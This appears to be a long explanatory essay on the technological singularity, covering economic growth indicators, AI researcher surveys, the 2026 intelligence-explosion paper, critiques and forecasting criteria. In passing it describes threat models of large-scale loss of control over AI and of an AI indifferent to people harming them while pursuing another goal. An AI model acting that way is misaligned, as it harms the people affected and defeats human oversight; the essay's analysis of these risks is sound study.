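In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of public indicators of AI's effects on the economy. One part, *Tracking the economic singularity*, keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It drops the ratio of capital to output because explosive growth could eventually push the ratio down, as each unit of capital produces more. Nordhaus's formula supports this change, since output per unit of capital (Y/K) rises in it. The Lab adds energy use, some other measures and interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon.

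On 1 July 2026, the Lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. It saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
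| Neutral | Output growth; multifactor productivity; labour productivity; total energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The Lab sets the ratings by fitting a trend to each indicator up to 2019 and simulating what would have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. If the simulations were right and the indicators independent, chance alone would produce about two mild ratings and probably no more than one strong one. The actual results are somewhat stronger evidence of a transformation than that, but both strong ratings come from shares that were already rising before modern AI and have continued to rise. Interest rates were still rated neutral in the June edition, in which Phil Trammell, an economist on the team, wrote that the macroeconomic data offered little evidence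 of rapid automation.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Lab, was more optimistic in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He saw this as a sign that earlier investment in AI was beginning to produce benefits, but wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. Even if productivity kept growing at 2.7% a year, output per hour would take 26 years to double.

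Others doubt that AI caused the increase. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed. That raises output per hour, but firms cutting surplus hours after a disruption can have the same effect. Growth in capital input also slowed, which is hard to explain if firms were replacing workers with machines.

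Building AI systems also adds to GDP before anyone uses them. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. It adds that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found underlying productivity gains close to zero once they removed the effect of this investment. In *Economists debate AI’s impact on US GDP growth*, Ovide (2026) found that some economists credited technology spending with half or more of growth in 2025, while others thought it had added very little. A major reason is that American firms import much of the equipment, and GDP excludes imports.

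The income figures are also open to dispute. Haver Analytics sees no AI-driven fall in labour's share through the first quarter of 2026. Its measure leaves out taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners of capital. The official measure includes them, so a surge in customs duties can lower labour's share even when no income has shifted from workers to owners of capital.

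### Bottlenecks

The main objection to explosive growth is that the slowest-growing essential input limits the whole economy. Suppose that labour earns 60% of income, that the amount and skill of labour stay fixed, and that information capital becomes unlimited. The effect on output depends on σ:

| σ | Greatest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.8 | 7.7-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

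Nordhaus's estimates of σ are too close to 1 to show which of the last two rows applies. The objection is also weaker against fast growth than against endless growth. An economy that became 7.7 times larger within ten years would grow by about 23% a year and pass Nordhaus's threshold, even if it later reached a ceiling.

A more basic reply is that σ describes the machines we have had so far. If a machine could do everything that a worker does, firms could build more of these machines, and labour would no longer be a scarce input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. In 1965, the economist and computer pioneer Herbert Simon expected computers to be able to do anything a person can do, but did not expect productivity growth to speed up greatly.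 Nordhaus similarly thought that if Simon was right about computers, he was probably wrong about productivity.

This reply works only if machines can do all the essential work, including physical work. Nordhaus mentions laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories and changing flat tyres. A robot might learn to change a tyre, but parents could still want to read bedtime stories themselves. If people spend a growing share of their income on services they want from other people, those services will slow measured growth however capable the machines are.

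Energy and materials could also become bottlenecks. Nordhaus answered that inputs can shrink as fast as output grows. He calculated that the energy needed for a computer operation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But computing is an extreme case. The energy needed to lift a tonne of steel can't be reduced in the same way, so an economy that grew by 20% a year for long would need far more energy or much less steel.

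### What growth figures leave out

The main advantage of the economic definition is that claims based on it can be publicly disproved. Statistical agencies publish most of the necessary figures, and people who disagree about whether machines can think can still agree on whether output grew by 20%. Meeting the definition also requires AI to be useful outside the computer industry, which setting a benchmark record does not.

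Growth in output doesn't show whether superhuman minds exist, however. Millions of machines with ordinary human ability might cause explosive growth, and a superintelligence might do little for GDP if its owners kept it out of the economy or if it harmed people before it made them richer. GDP also values goods at their market prices, so a cure that a machine supplied free could save millions of lives and barely raise GDP. Total output doesn't show who receives it either. In Nordhaus's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, and he treated who those owners would be as a political question.

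## What researchers outside futurism accept and reject

Inventors, philosophers, economists and novelists wrote most of the definitions above. AI researchers have given their own views in two panels, a series of surveys and a joint paper in September 2026. A 2009 panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Many researchers now take the idea seriously, though they rarely call it a singularity.

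### The AAAI panels

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI asked the members, who included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz and Oren Etzioni, to study the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxieties about AI. They met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

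*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a 2009 interim report by the panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panelists who studied these questions wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Other members worked on nearer-term problems, such as privacy, legal liability when a machine makes a costly mistake, and malware that could learn about its victims.

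This verdict is weaker evidence than the panelists' reputations suggest. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote and gave no argument against an intelligence explosion. The closest they came to a reason was that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms, and it is hard to be confident that an event is unlikely before defining it. When the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report in 2012, a commentator objected that people talk about the singularity only partly to avoid disaster, and that most who join the effort will do so "for happy reasons".

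In his slides *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, from about five years after the panel, Selman wrote that its members had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Horvitz and another panelist, Sheila McIlraith, are among the 22 people who wrote the September 2026 paper, which urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

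AAAI's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led a second panel, which reported in March 2025. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the report covers 17 topics, including AGI. Another chapter covers the gap between how people perceive AI and what it can do (AAAI, 2025). The panel also surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who doubts current approaches can still expect a better method within a few years, and AI developers have kept changing what "current approaches" means.

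### When researchers expect human-level machines

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, which they describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The respondents were participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

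Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon superintelligence would follow. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among the most-cited authors, the figures were 5% and 50%. Most respondents therefore found Chalmers's argument plausible if each step takes decades, but doubted that machines would become superintelligent within months.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest series of surveys and invites people who have published at leading AI venues. The sample sizes below come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its page for the newest survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Each date below is when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

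| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

HLMI has a stricter meaning here than in Müller and Bostrom's survey. AI Impacts defines it as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column gives the date for machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations are made up of tasks, this date should be no later than the one for HLMI, but in the newest survey it is 56 years later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

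One possible explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and nursery teachers, while "task" makes them think of things software already does. Neither date is a reliable forecast. How answers to the same question change over time is more informative, and both dates have moved much closer since 2022.

AI Impacts also asks the question in two ways. Some respondents name the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being reached, and others give the chance that it will be reached by a given year. The second way tends to produce later dates.

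The sample may also bias the results. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the newest survey and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts suspects that its sample includes too few staff from frontier companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. The answers also date from before AI systems wrote most of the code at those companies.

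### Whether researchers accept the explosion argument

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents to rate the chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

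About half of the respondents in 2016 and 54% in 2022 gave the argument at least an "about even" chance of being correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small majority did so in 2023. Support is weaker than these figures suggest, since only 29% of the 2016 respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct.

The wording also makes agreement fairly easy. The argument starts from AI that already does nearly all research, and its conclusion is only that a tenfold speed-up *could* follow. A researcher might accept this and still think AI will never do nearly all research. Even so, the field is split roughly in half on this question, so it no longer shares the 2009 panel's scepticism.

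Opinion on extreme outcomes has moved in the same direction. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. But in another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked to state their main concern in their own words. These results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and worry more about problems that are already here, but quoting either result alone would be misleading.

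Smaller studies reach researchers whom the large surveys miss. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, who disagreed about whether and when recursive improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian summary, 26.2% thought recursive self-improvement already existed and 2.9% thought it would never happen. Cybernews counted a system as recursively self-improving if it helps to make a better version of itself and can then continue with little human help. The sample is small, and respondents could easily disagree about how much help is "little".

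Researchers who know the same systems may differ this much because they hold different views of history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that debates about whether AGI would transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change, and much less about the machines. Their argument fits the surveys of AI's broad social effects. In one, the median expert expected AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", which is enormous but has precedents. The argument fits the dispute over the intelligence explosion less well, because some of the important quantities in that dispute can be measured.

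### The joint paper of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, try to estimate some of those quantities. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and people from two leading AI companies, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances "into months or less". This definition requires speed but not a machine far beyond human ability, although the group expects the process to produce one.

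Other researchers use the same term for different things:

| Source | What speeds up | How much |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | All technological progress | More than tenfold, in under five years |
| Chan and colleagues | Progress in AI | Years of advances in months or less |
| *AI Researchers' Views* | Growth of AI capabilities | Exponential, with each generation better and faster than the last |

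AI could pass the second test and fail the first if laboratories, factories and regulators kept other technology advancing at its old pace. The third definition is inconsistent, because growth is faster than exponential if every generation brings a bigger improvement and arrives sooner.

Chan and colleagues think an explosion driven by software alone is possible but give no probability. They estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. They then compare the returns to research effort (λ) with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas (β). Progress accelerates only if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

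The best estimates they found, for three areas of AI research, have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains that look like better software may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Other errors could make them too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training.

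Using average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the group calculates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which fits badly with the group's warning that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years, which would still be extraordinary but would give governments twice as long to respond.

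Training time could itself be a limit. A large training run can take three months or more, and the next generation of models can't help with research until its training ends. Developers can improve an existing model without starting again, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much improvement this will allow. Today's productivity gains are still too small for an intelligence explosion, but the group thinks newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

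The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and which was published that February, is more cautious. It treats a dramatic speed-up, with AI accelerating AI research, as one of several plausible courses up to 2030, along with a slowdown and continued progress at the current rate. Six people who worked on it, including Bengio and Hinton, also signed the September paper, so the two documents should not be counted as independent opinions.

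### Why they avoid the word "singularity"

This is partly because AI researchers got a bad reputation during the "AI winters", periods when they had promised far more than they could deliver, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Academics became wary of speculation and preferred rigorous results to predictions. "Singularity" was an especially risky word for them because the public associated it with Kurzweil's hopes and with films. Horvitz and Selman used Kurzweil's singularity as their example of the utopian view of AI.

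The newer terms also differ in meaning from "singularity". HLMI describes what a machine can do and at what cost, so researchers can survey people about it without assuming that anything dramatic will follow. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a mechanism, and researchers can study whether its conditions hold. "Singularity" suggests a point where something becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues use models that contain such a point, but they treat it as a breakdown of the mathematics, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

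Changing the name has not made the event easy to recognise. In 2009, some panelists asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". In 2026, Chan and colleagues say in a note that defining its onset precisely is "tricky" and leave it for future work.

### The singularity as a religious idea

The best-known comparison of the singularity to religion is a joke that calls it "the rapture of the nerds", in which technology lifts believers into heaven. The comparison is a weak argument against the singularity, because many people want a cure for cancer as fervently as others want salvation, and that has no bearing on whether medicine will find one.

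In *Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that belief in the singularity is a matter of faith. A fideist believes something on faith, without claiming to have evidence or proof. They compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, because both are momentous events that the believer has not seen and that are far away in time. A rational argument for such an event would need premises that a neutral person has good reason to accept, and an empirical argument would need relevant observations. They find that believers in an intelligence explosion have neither. They conclude that nobody is entitled to expect one, though they don't rule it out.

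This criticism of confident believers was reasonable in 2012. It is weaker against Chan and colleagues, who can point to AI systems that already carry out research tasks and who call their evidence preliminary. Their belief also comes in degrees, unlike most faith. But predicting an intelligence explosion from today's systems is still extrapolation, so the criticism still applies to anyone who treats the explosion as certain.

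Selmer Bringsjord rejects the singularity but still expects a great deal from AI. In Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy about the technology*, he doubted the 2023 survey's timeline but said that by 2050 AI could do the vast majority of present jobs in technologically advanced economies. He gave the example of a parcel that travels from a home in India to a cabin in the Adirondacks without human help, which he called "indubitable".

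The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *Software Immortals* (2012), focuses on the hope that people will outlive their bodies as software. This hope meets the same need as religious promises of an afterlife, and it relies on the disputed idea that a person is a pattern a computer could copy. Her objection is strong against Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which people merge with machines, but it doesn't affect whether AI research will accelerate, since an AI can improve another AI without anyone uploading their mind.

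### The singularity as marketing

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing term for a loose collection of automation technologies. In their view, people who promise a superintelligent paradise and those who warn of a superintelligent disaster both help sell the products by making them look immensely powerful. They say this also draws attention away from existing harms, such as surveillance, worse jobs and the use of people's work without permission.

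A financial motive does not make a claim false, and it cannot explain the views of the many people at universities who take the intelligence explosion seriously and have no product to sell. Financial motive is a much stronger objection when the companies that benefit from a claim also control the evidence for it. For example, Chan and colleagues rely on Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI carries out, and on statements by OpenAI and Google about how widely their staff use AI.

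Outside checks have not solved this problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a 5 November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors.

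Readers therefore can't check the central finding, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. Even if the finding is correct, a doubled pace fits two years of progress into one, which is much slower than fitting years of progress into months.

### The singularity as a mistake about intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the view of intelligence behind many of these forecasts. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she describes several fallacies that have made AI researchers overconfident. One is assuming that success at a narrow task is a first step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Another is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell argues that human thinking is closely tied to the body, emotions, desires and social life, and that we have little reason to believe anyone can separate a "pure" intelligence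 from these and then increase it without limit.

If she is right, there may be no single thing that could grow explosively, which is a deeper problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion than the diminishing returns that Walsh and Thorstad expect.

Systems that learned mostly from text have acquired a much wider range of skills than critics of narrow AI expected, which counts against part of their argument. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* observes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are confident AI won't do soon. Chan and colleagues can also avoid most of the dispute about human thinking, because their definition only requires machines to be good at AI research.

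The group can't completely avoid Mitchell's objection, because their model represents the quality of AI software by one number, A. They find it unclear how to weigh lower running costs against new abilities when measuring A. Most estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train a system, which shows only indirectly how much research the system could do. The objection therefore remains a practical measurement problem, and every forecast from these models depends on how researchers solve it.

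### Film plots and published arguments

Eden argues that many critics are attacking stories from film and television, which he calls "pulp" singularities, rather than published hypotheses about the singularity. In *The Terminator*, a hostile AI sends robots to hunt people down. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, which Eden considers highly unlikely because a human body produces about as much electricity as a potato and costs far more to feed.

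Eden writes that nearly all serious authors reject the robot uprising seen in films. They worry about a machine that is indifferent to people and harms them while pursuing some other goal. He complains that critics still argue against the film version, and that journalists have even attributed film plots to authors who had carefully distanced themselves from such plots.

This is a fair complaint about much of the press coverage. It also applies in part to the 2009 panel, whose first group discussed public fears from novels and movies alongside the published work on an intelligence explosion. But some of the confusion began with advocates of the singularity. Eden acknowledges that philosophers and scientists, including Stephen Hawking, have used films to explain what they mean.

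Eden's reply doesn't rebut the strongest critics. Bringsjord and his co-authors examined the reasons people give for expecting an intelligence explosion, Proudfoot examined the theory of mind behind digital immortality, and Mitchell examined the assumptions of working AI researchers. Two of those three criticisms appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Eden co-edited.

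## Criteria for judging a claim about the singularity

Arguments about the singularity often go nowhere because the two sides never agreed on what would settle them. A reader can get further by asking six questions about any claim that a singularity is coming or has begun:

1. What does the person making the claim mean by "singularity"?
2. What could somebody else measure to check it?
3. What would cause it?
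4. By what date, or within what range of dates, should it happen?
5. What result would count against the claim?
6. Could something more ordinary explain the same evidence?

The claim "The singularity is near" meets none of these criteria, while "A national economy will grow by more than 20% in some year before 2045, because AI will replace human labour" meets the first five. The sixth matters once the growth figures are available, because fast growth can have causes other than AI. Guyana's economy, for example, grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil.

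The requirement for a measurable quantity and a date comes from forecasting, where competition organizers have to settle each question without asking the forecasters what they meant. The requirement for a result that would count against the claim comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Philosophers of science had discussed causes and rival explanations long before him. Both forecasters and philosophers need clear definitions.

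### Falsifiability and its limits

Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" meets this criterion because one black swan would refute it. "There will be a singularity" rules out nothing, since a supporter can always reply that it hasn't happened yet. A single singularity would refute "There will never be a singularity", but no amount of waiting could prove it. Adding a date makes both claims testable.

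A predicted date is useful only if people can tell whether the event has happened. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has written of an "Omega point" around 2040, but Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* that a reader has to study his paper carefully to learn what would count as one.

Popper's test has well-known limits. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already observed that nobody tests a hypothesis on its own. Every prediction also depends on background assumptions, and when the prediction fails, people can blame an assumption instead of the hypothesis. Chalmers's qualification "absent defeaters" allows this too, because a supporter can always blame a defeater if no intelligence explosion comes. Listing the acceptable excuses in advance makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction.

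A claim that the singularity has a 60% chance of happening by 2045 is not refuted whether or not it happens. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together. The Brier score, where lower is better, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. One score shows very little about a forecaster's accuracy, and a singularity may happen only once. The best available substitute is the forecaster's record on nearer predictions, such as Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power.

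A claim can be falsifiable and still be silly. For example, a 1960 formula predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, which is about as falsifiable as a forecast can be.

### How well people have predicted AI

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a prediction gave a range. Under this rule, Vinge's 1993 prediction of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, which has passed, even though the range he gave has not ended.

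The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Predictors most often expected AI in 15 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

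Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Five people, including Kurzweil, Good and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and added that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

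Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, by what each person did:

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers have tended to predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, although the numbers are small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted year was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. This doesn't show that working on AGI gives people better information, because people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

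AI Impacts found a second bias. Public statements gave dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. This matters for the singularity because Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates are public statements.

Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument for distrusting the dates experts predict, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. Psychologists have found that experts do well on repeated tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive make only a few such predictions in a career and may not live long enough to learn whether they were right.

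### Grading a prediction

The same paper sets out a way to grade predictions. The grader first identifies the method behind the prediction, which could be a causal model, a trend extended without a known cause, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or somebody's authority. The grader then extracts a testable claim, identifies the hidden assumptions, and looks for evidence, using expert judgement only for whatever these steps leave unresolved.

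One unusual tool is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the model would still work. When Armstrong tried this on Moore's law, the law seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Hanson's series of growth modes did worse because it conflicts with many plausible beliefs about how technology and society develop. For instance, anyone who thinks the Industrial Revolution depended on a historical accident can't also treat its date as part of a regular pattern.

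Another way to judge a claim is to separate "grind", meaning ordinary work, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long a large amount of grind will take, but bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when a famous problem will be solved. A forecast that computers will match the brain's power by a certain year is a forecast of grind, and it gives a date for AI only if AI needs no further insights. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 both depend on this assumption.

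*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied the tools to five well-known cases, including the original Dartmouth conference on AI and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field. The scheme is good at showing where people disagree, but it doesn't produce a score, and graders still have to decide which assumptions are plausible.

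### A formal metric

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) tried to produce a score in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*. They give three conditions for a singularity: somebody must build an AGI, it must be possible to copy it, and its existence must become known. They consider the second condition settled, since von Neumann showed in the 1940s that machines can reproduce themselves, and the third nearly certain, because secrets get out. Their calculation therefore covers only the first condition.

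They list nine abilities, such as learning, creativity and overcoming apparent contradictions, and give each a starting probability of 50%. They then update these using seven achievements, from Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 to AlphaZero's mastery of Go in 2017. The rule for updating is Bayes' theorem:

P(h|e) = P(e|h)·P(h) / [P(e|h)·P(h) + P(e|not h)·P(not h)]

Here h is the hypothesis and e the evidence. The final figure, 83%, is the average of the nine results.

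Bayes' theorem is sound, but the inputs are Lara and colleagues' own judgements. Deep Blue's victory raises their probability for problem-solving from 50% to 85%, which requires the victory to be almost six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. That is hard to believe, because a fast enough search program could beat the world champion whether or not AGI was on its way. If the victory had an 85% chance in one case and an 80% chance in the other, the probability would rise only to 52%. Lara and colleagues quote the mathematician George Polya's rule that a result nobody doubted adds almost no support to a hypothesis. This rule is the question about ordinary explanations in mathematical form, and they don't apply it strictly enough.

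The average is also the wrong way to combine the results. Two of the nine abilities have no evidence and stay at 50%, and a third reaches only 60%. If an AGI needs all nine and they are independent, the score should be the product of their probabilities, which is 14%. The list also contains only successes, so failures cannot lower the score.

Even a perfect version of this metric would measure the wrong thing. An AGI that everyone knew about and could copy would meet all three conditions even if it never improved itself and the economy grew at its usual pace. An intelligence explosion inside a secretive laboratory would not meet the third condition until it became public.

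### Forecasting questions

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, has to define AI milestones precisely enough to settle questions about them. Its question on general AI, copied on the prediction market Manifold as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to do all of the following. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions across many subjects, and solve programming problems.

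These requirements are much clearer than "human-level AI". A Turing test also needs exact rules. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes with ordinary users is very different from two hours with hostile judges. Anil Seth told Live Science that the test measures "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". Longer tests with better judges weaken this criticism but don't remove it.

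An older Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has less demanding requirements. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met three of the four, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with a weak Turing test, GPT-3 with a test of common-sense language understanding, and GPT-4 with a school mathematics exam, which left only an old Atari game. His tally combines three models, whereas the question is about a single system. It also shows that a milestone can stay officially open because nobody has run the last test under the right conditions.

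A system could meet every requirement in either question without a singularity occurring. All the tasks are short, and a machine that does each of them well might still be unable to run a six-month project. The forecasters also expect a gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence. In October 2025, their median estimate of that gap was 33 months, with a range from 9 months to 11 years.

The questions could also miss a singularity, because an AI that was very good at AI research could start an intelligence explosion while it still couldn't build model cars.

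### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expect very different things from the technology. On 30 December 2024 they agreed on a test. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Four are tasks for ordinary adults, two require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the best people can do:

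- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn a new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-quality books
- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries
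- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Judges chosen by both men decide the result. They can count a task as done if it is technically feasible with modest resources, roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This avoids the Atari problem, because AI doesn't lose a point for a task that no company cared to try. The tasks can't be done by ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed.

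Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he does. Brundage's side of the bet makes financial sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Because both sides agreed on the terms beforehand, the result should be more likely to change somebody's mind than most arguments about AI.

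However, the bet is about AGI. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they don't mention a singularity. Marcus has since used the tasks to argue against a singularity. According to Live Science, he takes "singularity" to mean a step beyond AGI and calls the idea that AI has already passed that point "laughable".

That argument works for his definition but not for all the others. Brundage could win the bet without AI making any great scientific discovery, since the bet allows for two failed tasks. He could lose even if AI automated AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, because its novels, screenplays and film summaries might still be poor. Some of the tasks also depend on taste, and two critics can easily disagree about whether a book deserves a Pulitzer. Judges may need years to see whether a discovery changed its field.

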